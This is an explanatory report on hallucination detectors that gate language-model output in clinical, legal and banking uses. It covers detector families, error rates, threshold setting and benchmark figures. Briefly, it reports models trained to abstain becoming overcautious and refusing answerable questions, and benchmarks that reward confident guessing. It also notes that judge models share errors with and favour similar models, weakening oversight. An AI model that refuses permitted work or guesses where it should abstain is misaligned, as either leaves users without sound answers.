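# Hallucination detectors as gates in high-stakes uses of language models: effects on safety and responsibility for thresholds

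## What a hallucination gate is and where it is used

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Much of this text is accurate, but some is false or made up and reads just as smoothly. Researchers call such output a hallucination. A hallucination gate is a check between the model and the person who would act on its answer. Software scores how likely each piece of output is to be a hallucination, and a rule then releases the output, holds it back, rewrites it or sends it to a person.

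Hospitals, law firms and banks have an interest in such checks because a wrong dose or an invented court ruling can do damage before anybody notices it. But a gate lets some wrong answers through and stops some right ones, and the choice of cut-off determines how many of each. The debate over gates is therefore about both safety (whether they leave patients and clients better off) and responsibility (who picks the cut-off and who answers for it).

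### False, or merely unsupported

Researchers do not agree on a definition of "hallucination". *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) reviews 21 sources and reports that some researchers mean fabricated content, while others include factual errors, faulty reasoning or false citations. These differences make hallucination rates from different studies hard to compare. The most important distinction for gates is between statements that are false about the world and statements that lack support in the source they should rest on.

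Suppose a model drafts a clinical note from the recording of a visit. The patient mistakenly tells the doctor that she had her appendix out in 2015, when surgeons actually removed her gallbladder. Nobody mentions allergies. The draft note includes "Appendectomy in 2015" and "No known drug allergies".

A grounding check tests whether a given source supports each claim. With the transcript as the source, it would pass the false sentence about the appendectomy, which the transcript fully supports, and stop the sentence about allergies, which has no support there but may well be true. A check against an accurate surgical record would catch the appendectomy error. Neither check can replace the other. The possibility that the allergy sentence is true doesn't make it harmless, because a doctor who prescribes penicillin next month will take it to mean that somebody asked about allergies.

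Both sentences are hallucinations on the broad definition, which covers any output that is presented as fact but is false or unsupported by its proper source. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), who work at the Canadian bank CIBC, define the term about as broadly in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*. Their paper shows what a gate looks like from inside a company that might run one.

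### One answer on its way to a reader

In one example, someone asks a bank's model whether the Bank of Canada intends to raise interest rates in the fourth quarter of 2025, and the model drafts the reply "Yes, it does."

The detector, the method that scores the draft, is used next. In this very simple case, a second prompt has the model rate its confidence in the draft from 0 to 1, and the model returns 0.65. Taken at face value, this means a 0.35 chance that the draft is wrong. Other detectors compare several drafts with one another or check the draft against documents.

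That number has no effect until somebody sets a threshold, the score at which the gate stops releasing output. If the bank sets the threshold at 0.20, the gate stops this draft, but at 0.40 the draft goes straight to the reader.

Pesaranghader and Li propose that a low-confidence draft then trigger a search for evidence, or some other verification, before the user sees anything. The gate could also abstain, either by giving no answer or by reporting that no reliable answer is available. It could also defer, which means abstaining and handing the case to a person. The user may therefore receive the original draft, a repaired draft, a notice, or a reply from a member of staff, and may not be able to tell the first two apart.

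Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, put the decision in general form. For a question x and a draft y, a function r(x, y) runs from 0 (return the draft) to 1 (refuse completely). It depends on three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- a(x), how answerable the question is
- c(x, y), the model's confidence in its draft
- h, how well the question and the draft fit human values such as safety and privacy

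The system refuses if any of the three is 0 and answers if all are 1. In every other case, a function M combines them. A hallucination gate works mainly on c. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a weapon is acting on h, and its refusal doesn't indicate whether the answer would have been true. The survey leaves M to the system's designer, who might use a weighted average, a logical rule or a custom threshold, so the formula doesn't settle the bank's choice between 0.20 and 0.40.

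### The four outcomes

Every answer that reaches a gate is either right or wrong, and the gate either releases it or stops it. Take 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a gate that sorts them as follows. (The numbers are invented, for the arithmetic.)

| | Gate releases | Gate stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

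Four rates describe this gate. The **catch rate** is the share of wrong answers that it stops (70 out of 100, or 70%). The **false-alarm rate** is the share of right answers that it stops (90 out of 900, or 10%). **Coverage** is the share of all cases in which it releases an answer (84%). The **residual error rate** is the share of released answers that are wrong (30 out of 840, or about 3.6%). Technical papers call this selective risk.

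The first two rates describe the detector at a given threshold. The other two also depend on how often the model is wrong to begin with. Write e for that starting error rate, s for the catch rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Then:

coverage = e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − f)

residual error rate = e(1 − s) / coverage

The same gate can look good or bad depending on which rate is reported. More than 96% of the answers it releases are right, but it misses three in ten wrong answers, and more than half of the answers it stops (90 of 160) are right. A stricter threshold would raise both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, so nobody can judge a gate from one of them alone. The four rates also don't measure how bad an error is. A tenfold overdose and a misspelt street name each count as one wrong answer.

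If the same gate is used with a better model that gets only 20 of 1,000 answers wrong, it stops 14 of those and lets 6 through, and the residual error rate falls to about 0.7%. But it also stops 98 right answers, so seven out of eight of its alarms are now false. These figures assume that the detector still catches 70% of the errors, which may be generous, since the errors that remain in a better model could be harder to spot. Either way, a better model changes how useful the gate is, and a threshold that suited the old model may not suit the new one.

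### Where gates are in use or on offer

In clinical documentation, a model drafts a note from the recording of a visit, and the natural gate is a check that the transcript supports the note.

For questions about medical guidelines, the source is a library of documents from which the system retrieves passages before it answers. Heydari and Alavi describe a 2025 study that tested such a system in urology on 150 questions. When asked about "Aadhises", a disease that does not exist, the system identified the name as fabricated and declined to answer. It abstained as intended, but one invented disease is weak evidence of how the system handles real questions that its library barely covers.

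Legal research needs a check that the authorities and documents behind a piece of work exist and support it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes a benchmark that the testing firm runs with the legal AI company Harvey, using 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice. Work that meets every other criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. The benchmark grades models and does not screen live work, but a law firm that wants this strictness could use the same kind of rule in a gate.

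In banking, Pesaranghader and Li discuss customer chatbots, which could cost somebody money by misstating an insurance limit, and models that extract figures from financial documents. They also want checks on reasoning. In one of their examples, a model correctly rejects a mortgage application but cites a ratio of 0.7 instead of the guideline's 0.6. A gate that checked only the final answer would pass the response.

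Some of these gates act before anybody reads the output, and others show the reader a flag. The CIBC paper contains both kinds. In customer-facing chat, a low confidence score can suppress a draft or send it for verification, and the customer never learns that there was a draft. In document extraction, the system flags an unstable value for a field such as an interest rate, and an employee checks it by hand. The urology system falls in between, because the user sees the refusal but not what the system would have written. A clinical-note gate could either delete "No known drug allergies" before the doctor opens the note or leave the sentence in place and highlight it. Deleting it makes the note tidier but leaves the doctor with no sign that the question of allergies is still open.

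### Models that decline by themselves

A model can also abstain without a gate if its developer has trained it to. In the basic method, which Wen and colleagues describe, developers take questions that the model gets wrong or is unsure about, replace its answers with "I don't know", and train it further on the result. One group found that the learned abstention carries over between tasks, but another found that it generalises poorly across subjects and models. Two further studies found that such training made models too cautious, causing false alarms in which they refused questions they could have answered.

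Artificial Analysis measures this tendency with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in fields that include health, law and business. Its "hallucination rate" measures guessing. It counts the questions that a model answered wrongly as a share of all those it did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. A rate of 50% means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions in that group, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

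Leading models differ widely in how often they guess on such questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of them at its maximum effort setting. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%. In early December, the firm's leaderboard still had Argon at 4% and also listed Carbon at 4%, but at medium effort, whereas the earlier 11% was at high effort. A setting that a customer might change for speed or cost can therefore also change how often the model guesses.

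The firm also publishes accuracy, and a net score equal to right answers minus wrong ones. From these it is possible to work out roughly what each model did with every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |
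| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 13% |

Only 4% of the answers Argon gives are wrong, the lowest rate on the leaderboard, but it leaves half the questions without a full answer. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the leaderboard, gets 31 more questions right than Argon and 10 more wrong. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a missing one, and that differs between a pharmacy and a quiz.

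These error rates come from questions that are hard by design, so they will not carry over to a clinic. They also depend on which questions are included. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for that model in September, on an earlier version of the test from which the firm later removed questions that had become too easy. A test of recall also does not measure whether a model adds an unsupported sentence to a clinical note.

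Models have improved. When *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, the best accuracy was 39%, shared by Grok 4 and GPT-5, which had guessing rates of 64% and 81% respectively. The best accuracy is now 79%, on a harder set of questions. OpenAI also reports a hallucination rate of 2% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 9.4% for its predecessor, although Fortune (2026) found that the company had changed these figures from 4.2% and 12.2% on the day of the launch. The 2% is compatible with the 50% that Artificial Analysis reported for the same model, because Artificial Analysis leaves questions the model gets right out of its calculation.

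Gates are needed partly because of volume. A hospital group that generates 10,000 answers a day with an error rate of 2% still produces 200 wrong ones, and their wording doesn't show that they are wrong. The strongest models also still guess, even though they know more. By the arithmetic above, Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on more than half of the questions it fails to get right.

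The other reason to use an external gate is control over when the system declines to answer. The developer trains a model's willingness to decline once, for all its customers. A hospital that wants more caution about drug doses than about appointment times can ask for it in a prompt, but it cannot retrain the model. With an external gate, someone can set a threshold for one task and change it later without changing the model. The gate can also use information the model may never have seen, such as that morning's transcript or the hospital's formulary. However, adding a gate to a model that already declines some questions loses more answers as well as catching more errors. Argon already leaves half of the hard questions without a full answer, and each false alarm from a gate removes an answer from the other half.

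## How detectors score an answer and which errors they miss

A gate's missed errors and false alarms both depend on the detector's score. Detectors fall into five families according to what they examine: the probabilities of the words, several answers to the same question, the model's internal activity, an outside source, or a second model's verdict. Detectors in each family score certain kinds of wrong answers as safe, and moving the threshold catches few of them.

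Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes detectors easier to compare. But it also means a hospital can't tell from AUROC what share of wrong answers a detector would catch at the hospital's chosen threshold, or what share of right answers it would flag by mistake.

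### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The simplest detector averages the log probabilities of the tokens in the answer and gives the answer a high risk score if the average is low. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated the probabilities, but the company that runs the model has to make them available.

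Averaging token probabilities can hide a model's low confidence in the one token that matters. Suppose a sentence about a drug has 20 tokens. Nineteen have a probability of 0.98 each, and the remaining token, the dose, has a probability of 0.40. The geometric mean is 0.94, so the sentence looks safe, although the model gave the alternatives to that dose a combined probability of 0.60.

The detector in *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) keeps the detail that averaging discards. It takes the probabilities of the 20 most likely candidates at each step and passes the whole sequence to a small neural network trained on about 60,000 labelled answers. It reached an AUROC of 72%. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed errors and false alarms, the full sequence gave 0.67, while the best method using only summary figures for the whole answer gave 0.43.

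Token probabilities also combine uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model may split its probability between "twice daily" and "every 12 hours" even when the dose is not in doubt. More seriously, it may give a wrong dose a probability of 0.99. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found almost no difference in average token probability between hallucinated and correct answers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, average token probability was barely better than chance at detecting hallucinations.

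### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that has no firm basis for an answer may give a different one each time. Detectors in this family put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and measure how much the answers disagree. They work even with a closed model, but the model has to generate several answers to each question. Some compare the wording of the answers, while semantic entropy compares their meaning and so counts "5 mg twice daily" and "5 mg every 12 hours" as the same answer.

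The system first samples K answers. A smaller model, which estimates whether one sentence implies another, then puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. The last step is to compute the share of answers in each cluster and the entropy of those shares. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula in this form:

pₖ = (number of answers in cluster k) / K

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose that a doctor asks about a drug and the system samples ten answers. Five give a dose of 5 mg, three give 10 mg and two give 50 mg. Then:

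H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

Ten different doses would give the maximum, ln 10 = 2.30, so this question scores 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gate with a threshold of 0.30 would stop the answer. The score applies to the question rather than to any one answer, so the gate would stop "5 mg" even if that is the right dose.

Now suppose that the right dose is 5 mg but all ten answers give 50 mg. There is one cluster, with a share of 1:

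H = −(1 × ln 1) = 0

If a model gives the same tenfold overdose in all ten samples, a detector that measures disagreement between samples gives it a score of zero, the lowest possible, and the gate releases it at any threshold above zero. The overdose is a **confidently wrong answer**, meaning one that the detector scores as safe because the model gives it consistently or with high probability. Taking a hundred samples instead of ten won't help if the model gives the same dose every time, and neither will a stricter threshold. Such answers therefore limit how low an error rate anyone can promise for the gate.

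Hallucinations that a model repeats consistently are not rare. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama-3-8B answered each question in a reading-comprehension set ten times, and in about 12% of the hallucinations all ten answers were identical. The share with zero semantic entropy could be higher, because answers can differ in wording and mean the same thing. The test covered one small model and one set of questions, and the share will vary across models and questions.

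Rephrasing a question exposes some errors that repeating it does not. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates wrong answers that disappear when the question is reworded from those that persist. It calls the persistent kind "confabulation", which is confusing because the researchers who popularized semantic entropy used that word for arbitrary, changeable errors.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published their results on semantic entropy in *Nature* in 2024. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that they showed the method could detect a subset of hallucinations and also worked on new questions. They did not present it as a test for every kind of error. Later comparisons have been less favourable to the method, even on short factual questions.

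*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions, using four small open models from the Llama and Qwen families. None of these models is close to today's leading systems. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the four models for some of the detectors.

| Detector | Question answering | Answers from retrieved documents | Summaries |
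|---|---|---|---|
| Model states its own confidence | 62–68% | 60–68% | 51–56% |
| Average token probability | 67–76% | 62–74% | 54–64% |
| Contradictions between samples (SelfCheckGPT) | 63–74% | 61–71% | 59–70% |
| Semantic entropy | 59–66% | 51–61% | 52–56% |
| Trained probe (SAPLMA) | 74–81% | 70–78% | 57–67% |

On question answering, the average token probability beat semantic entropy with all four models and took a fraction of the computation. Li and colleagues took five samples per question, and more samples might have helped semantic entropy somewhat. Summarising is the closest of these tasks to drafting a clinical note, and none of the 16 detectors exceeded 70% on it.

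Clustering can cause errors. Li and Du (2026) point out in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that the usual procedure depends on the order in which it takes the answers and on unreliable judgements of whether two answers mean the same. If the smaller model wrongly merged "5 mg" with "10 mg" in the first dose example, the split would become 8/2 and the entropy would fall from 1.03 to 0.50.

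Detectors do no better on medical images. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026) reports results for 16 combinations of a model and a dataset of questions about medical images. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 57%, and the best method, which the paper introduces, averaged 68%.

Detectors can also miss errors in long answers because each new sentence builds on the ones before it. Once a model has invented a clinical trial, it can fluently add the trial's size and result. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this in four Qwen models. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than on the first in a run, and the follow-on fabrications were nearly four times as numerous. A gate that checks each claim separately could therefore stop the first fabrication and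 pass the rest.

### Probes on a model's internal activations

As it produces each token, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and estimates whether the answer is wrong. In a typical design, h is the list of activations at one layer after the last token of the answer (8,192 numbers in Llama-3.3-70B), and the probe computes:

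risk = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weights w and b come from training on answers labelled right or wrong. A trained probe takes little compute to run because it needs only one answer, but it needs access to the model's internals. A hospital that uses a closed model over the internet can't build one unless the developer cooperates.

Unlike semantic entropy, a probe could in principle catch the wrong dose that came back ten times, because the activations may contain signs of an error that don't appear in the text. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in ten models, using answerable and unanswerable questions. Before the model wrote anything, they compared its strongest candidate for starting an answer with its strongest candidate for starting a reply such as "I don't know". The difference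 separated the two kinds of question with an average AUROC of 81%, but for 27% of the unanswerable questions the candidate for starting an answer was the stronger one. A small network trained on selected activations made the right choice 12 percentage points more often than picking the stronger candidate did.

That is good evidence that models contain usable information that their answers don't reflect, but it comes from questions that had no answer. If a model has learned a wrong dose from its training data, its activations may look much like those for a correct dose.

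Popular misconceptions come closer to that case. On TruthfulQA, Hussain and Kantarcioglu got an AUROC of 75% from the best probe that passed their checks, compared with 56% from SelfCheckGPT. They also tried a probe based on how much the activations varied over ten samples, and its AUROC was 27%, far below chance. The myths produced less variation than the truths, so the probe usually scored wrong answers as safer than correct ones.

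Probes can do poorly on questions unlike the examples they were trained on. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained one on a general question set called HaluBench, it scored 80% on new questions from that set, but 52% on medical questions and 48% on legal ones. A bank or hospital would therefore have to label its own examples, and probably label new ones when it changes the model. Some probes don't need these labels because they are trained to predict semantic entropy from a single answer. This avoids sampling several answers, but a probe that predicts entropy perfectly would also give the tenfold overdose a score of zero.

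### Grounding checks

A grounding check compares the answer with a source, without using the model's confidence in the answer. It splits the answer into single claims, retrieves the passages that seem relevant to each, and has a model label each claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. The check works only if the source, such as a transcript or a guideline, covers the question and the search finds the right passage.

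Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, examined the work of such a check claim by claim. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against five passages from European heart guidelines. The researchers then audited all 606 claims that the checker had flagged as contradicted, and a practising doctor confirmed the ones they judged to be real errors:

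| What the audit found | Flags |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 |
| The claim was consistent with the guideline, and the checker was wrong | 235 |
| Another source supported the claim, and the guideline did not directly contradict it | 50 |
| The claim followed a different edition of the guideline | 37 |

Between 45% and 51% of the flags were real errors, depending on how the search worked. A single run caught 36–41% of the errors the audit confirmed, and three runs together caught 71–80%. These catch rates are probably too high, because the audit did not cover questions where the checker never flagged anything.

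The doctor also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. From this sample, Masimov and colleagues estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%. This figure can be low even if the checker catches only a small share of errors, because most of the claims were right to begin with. The errors that got through were near misses. Two answers, for instance, gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170.

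A retrieved passage can be accurate but concern the wrong patient. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), a study of how such checks handle long medical answers, includes this among its error types, as when the evidence covers only the general population but the answer concerns a subgroup such as pregnant women. An answer that recommends a dose for a pregnant woman could pass because the retrieved passage says the dose is safe for most adults.

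The check also fails when the source is wrong. It passes a false claim that repeats the source's error, as in the appendectomy example, and it can stop a true claim that contradicts that error. Suppose a hospital's library still holds a withdrawn guideline that recommends 10 mg, and the current one recommends 5 mg. The check would pass an answer of 10 mg and stop the correct answer of 5 mg. Similarly, the claims behind the 37 flags in the last row of the table would have passed if the library had held the other edition of the source.

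These detectors also miss omissions, because they check the claims in the answer one at a time and a missing fact never gets a score. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the draft note leaves it out, the transcript may still fully support every sentence in the note. Deleting more sentences can only reduce the number of flags, down to zero for an empty note.

Finding omissions takes a second check in the opposite direction, which lists the facts in the source and looks for each one in the answer. Somebody has to decide which facts are important enough to include. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested models on a related task, finding flaws in chains of reasoning. They caught 70–94% of contradictions but only 30–68% of omissions. Detection of omissions rose from 31% with a general prompt to 79% with one that listed the types of error, and both prompts produced false alarms on 20%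 of the sound chains. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also produced false alarms on half of the sound chains.

A gate that deletes or highlights single sentences also has to find the right sentence. *MedHal-Loc* (2026) tested this on 300 medical texts with deliberately inserted errors. Three of the four detectors that point to a specific passage located errors much better than chance. The fourth, which breaks text into linked facts and is supposed to make its decisions explainable that way, did no better than chance. Detectors that were better at recognising that a text contained an error were not necessarily better at locating it.

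### A second model as judge

Detectors in the last family use a second model to judge whether the answer is right. This judge receives the question and the answer, sometimes with reference material, and returns a verdict or a score. The method is easy to set up and needs no access to the model that wrote the answer. Without reference material, though, the judge can rely only on its own training.

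A judge model can miss an error when it is related to the model that wrote the answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the medical literature, explains that models from one family often share training data and gaps in knowledge. If both models learned the same outdated dose, the judge will approve it.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often different models make the same mistake. When two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

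Using a judge from another company gives only limited protection against shared errors. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company raised the overlap in models' errors by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Most of the overlap also existed between models from different companies, and it was larger for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

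A model that would choose a wrong option itself may not approve it in another model's answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested approval directly, with 37 models on nine sets of problems. Filtering answers through a judge model improved accuracy most when the judge came from a different family than the model that answered, and least when a model judged its own answers. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

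*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions, raises the objection that a lenient judge would accept many wrong answers whoever wrote them. But in the results of Lu and colleagues, acceptance went up for answers from related models and down for answers from unrelated ones. Leniency alone can't explain that difference, so shared errors are the more likely cause. Judges helped most with mathematics and logic, where a reader can check the steps, but many hallucinations concern plain facts, which have no steps to check.

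In a medical example, Masimov and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same passages that GPT-4.1-mini had used and asked it to judge the flagged claims again. GPT-5.4 also rejected 113 of the 235 claims that the smaller model had wrongly rejected, repeating nearly half of that model's false alarms. This result doesn't cover missed errors, and both models come from OpenAI.

Among the accepted claims that the doctor reviewed, 3 of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the 89 on which both models agreed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a hospital with limited staff time should check the disputed claims first.

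Changing the type of judge may not remove the overlap in errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised "decision models" at grading work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at a high effort setting.

### A gate that combined several signals

Since the families miss different errors, an obvious response is to combine them. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built a gate from three signals, each between 0 and 1:

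- A, the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority
- P, the overlap between the answers to the original question and to a rephrased version
- C, the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text

The risk score was S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3, and the gate stopped any answer that scored above 0.55. The test had 50 questions, ten in each of five groups: the supplied text contained the answer, there was no answer, two sources contradicted each other, the text was on the right topic but lacked the answer, or the question was unanswerable and came with instructions to give a confident reply anyway. The three models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, were already old by 2026.

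The gate passed every answerable question, but it often failed when the two sources contradicted each other. It should have abstained on these items, yet with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o it released answers to seven of the ten. The model had picked one source and repeated it. Hintsanen reports that A was at least 0.67, P at least 0.46 and C at least 0.26 in these cases. Even if all three had been at their lowest at once, S would have been 0.54, just under the threshold. The samples agreed and the answer appeared in the text, so adding a crude grounding check to two consistency checks did not help.

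A plain instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient did better. It prevented every hallucination with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, but it also led them to refuse one of the ten answerable questions. Adding the gate to the instruction did not change the overall results for these two models. With GPT-3.5-turbo, which followed the instruction less reliably, the combination reduced hallucinations from 6% (three items) to 4% (two items).

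Another test used 100 questions with no supporting text. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62 when instructed to, while the gate stopped all 100. But the test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one, and C is zero by definition when there is no text. The test therefore measured how reliably the gate stops unsupported answers, not how well it separates true answers from false ones.

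The study is small, its items are artificial, and all three models come from one company. The full system needs about 22 model calls per question. The study still shows how a confidently wrong answer can satisfy several signals at once, and Hintsanen suggests adding a separate check for contradictions between the sources.

### How labels change the results

Calculating an AUROC requires first labeling each answer as correct or wrong. One quick method is to count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) counts an answer as correct if it scores at least 0.5 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. If the reference is "The dose is 5 mg twice a day", the answer "The dose is 50 mg twice a day" would count as correct with a score of 0.88, because seven of the eight words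 match.

*DRIFT* (2026) rejects this kind of matching as unreliable and instead uses GPT-4o to compare each answer with the reference. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for the results in the table of detectors. A model given the reference answer will handle the dose example better, but it makes its own errors, and a detector may get credit for reproducing them. If Masimov and colleagues had trusted their checker, they would have counted about twice as many hallucinations as there were.

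Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a more basic problem in the test sets. They ran 22 detection methods on six sets, including a medical and a legal one. In four of the six, the prompt contained both the correct and the hallucinated answer. A simple comparison of the two texts, with no access to any model, reached an AUROC of 98% on one general set, 89% on the legal set and 71% on the medical set. High scores on such sets may have little to do with detecting hallucinations. Most of the real detectors performed close to chance on the legal questions.

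The other two sets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, contained freely written answers. An automated judge labeled HaluBench, and human experts labeled RAGTruth. Two trained probes reached 91% on HaluBench, although the text comparison alone reached 77%. The same probes scored 46–47% on RAGTruth, no better than guessing. The paper's text gives a range of 43% to 57% for all the methods on RAGTruth, but its results table also lists one at 78% and one at 39%.

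Li and colleagues also used material from RAGTruth, with labels from GPT-4o-mini. In their study, SAPLMA, one of the same probe designs, reached 70–78%. The two studies used different models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. But a probe trained on automated labels may partly learn which answers an automated judge flags.

Exam questions come with an answer key, so a detector's error rates can be calculated directly. *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2025) reports an AUROC of 95% for a detector that separates right from wrong options in US medical licensing questions. The detector flagged 94% of the wrong options and 21% of the right ones. Of the options it classed as fact, 19% were still wrong, largely because three-quarters of all the options were wrong. If only 10% of answers were wrong and the detector flagged the same proportions, 0.8% of the answers it classed as fact would be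 wrong, but the gate would still stop a fifth of the right answers. A free-text clinical note has no answer key, so doctors would have to label a sample of notes by hand before a hospital could calculate these rates for its own gate.

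## How a threshold is set and whether it holds the error rate it promises

People can set a gate's threshold by weighing the harm of releasing a wrong answer against the harm of withholding an answer, which gives a limit on the risk of each answer. They can also choose a target error rate, such as at most 2% wrong among the answers released, which limits the average risk. With either method, the real error rate can be higher than planned, because detector scores are rarely accurate probabilities and the labelled sets used to check them are often small.

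### Weighing a wrong answer against a missing one

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being wrong. Releasing a wrong answer costs H and stopping a right one costs W, while the other two outcomes cost nothing. The expected costs are:

release: pH

stop: (1 − p)W

Releasing is cheaper when pH < (1 − p)W, which rearranges to:

p < W / (W + H)

If a wrong dose is 99 times as bad as a missing one, then W = 1 and H = 99, and the gate should release an answer only if its chance of being wrong is below 1%. Only the ratio of H to W matters. In the earlier bank example, a threshold of 0.20 suits a bank that considers a wrong answer four times as bad as a missing one, and 0.40 suits a bank that considers it 1.5 times as bad.

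If every stopped answer is deferred to staff for review, at a cost of R each, the limit becomes (W + R) / (W + H). With R = 1, it rises from 1% to 2%. The rule therefore releases riskier answers when review is more expensive, and the limit depends heavily on whose costs are counted.

In 1970, C. K. Chow published a version of this threshold rule for pattern-recognition systems. An error counts as a loss of 1, an abstention counts as a loss of c, and the system answers only if its chance of being right is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system needs a confidence above 0.8 and so answers whether its confidence is 0.88 or 0.96. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that can abstain, uses separate losses for correct, rejected and wrong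 predictions.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose the same rule as a way to score language models. The examiner states a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 3 points at t = 0.75, 9 at t = 0.9 and 99 at t = 0.99. This penalty is the ratio H/W, so t = 0.99 corresponds to the 1% limit above.

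They object that most benchmarks set t to zero by giving no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined most of the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if a wrong answer loses one point, it scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

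The same incentive discourages gates. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple gate in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. Based on the scores they report for Gemini 3 Pro, the gate cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, and right answers from 71% to 61%. The share of released answers that were wrong fell from 28% to 13%, but a leaderboard that counts only right answers would give the model a lower score with the gate.

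### Telling the model the stakes

If a model could accurately estimate its own chance of being wrong, a developer could state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt and would not need a separate gate. Kalai and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is the score for never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong, although under the stated scoring it should have answered only when it was more than 75% likely to be right.

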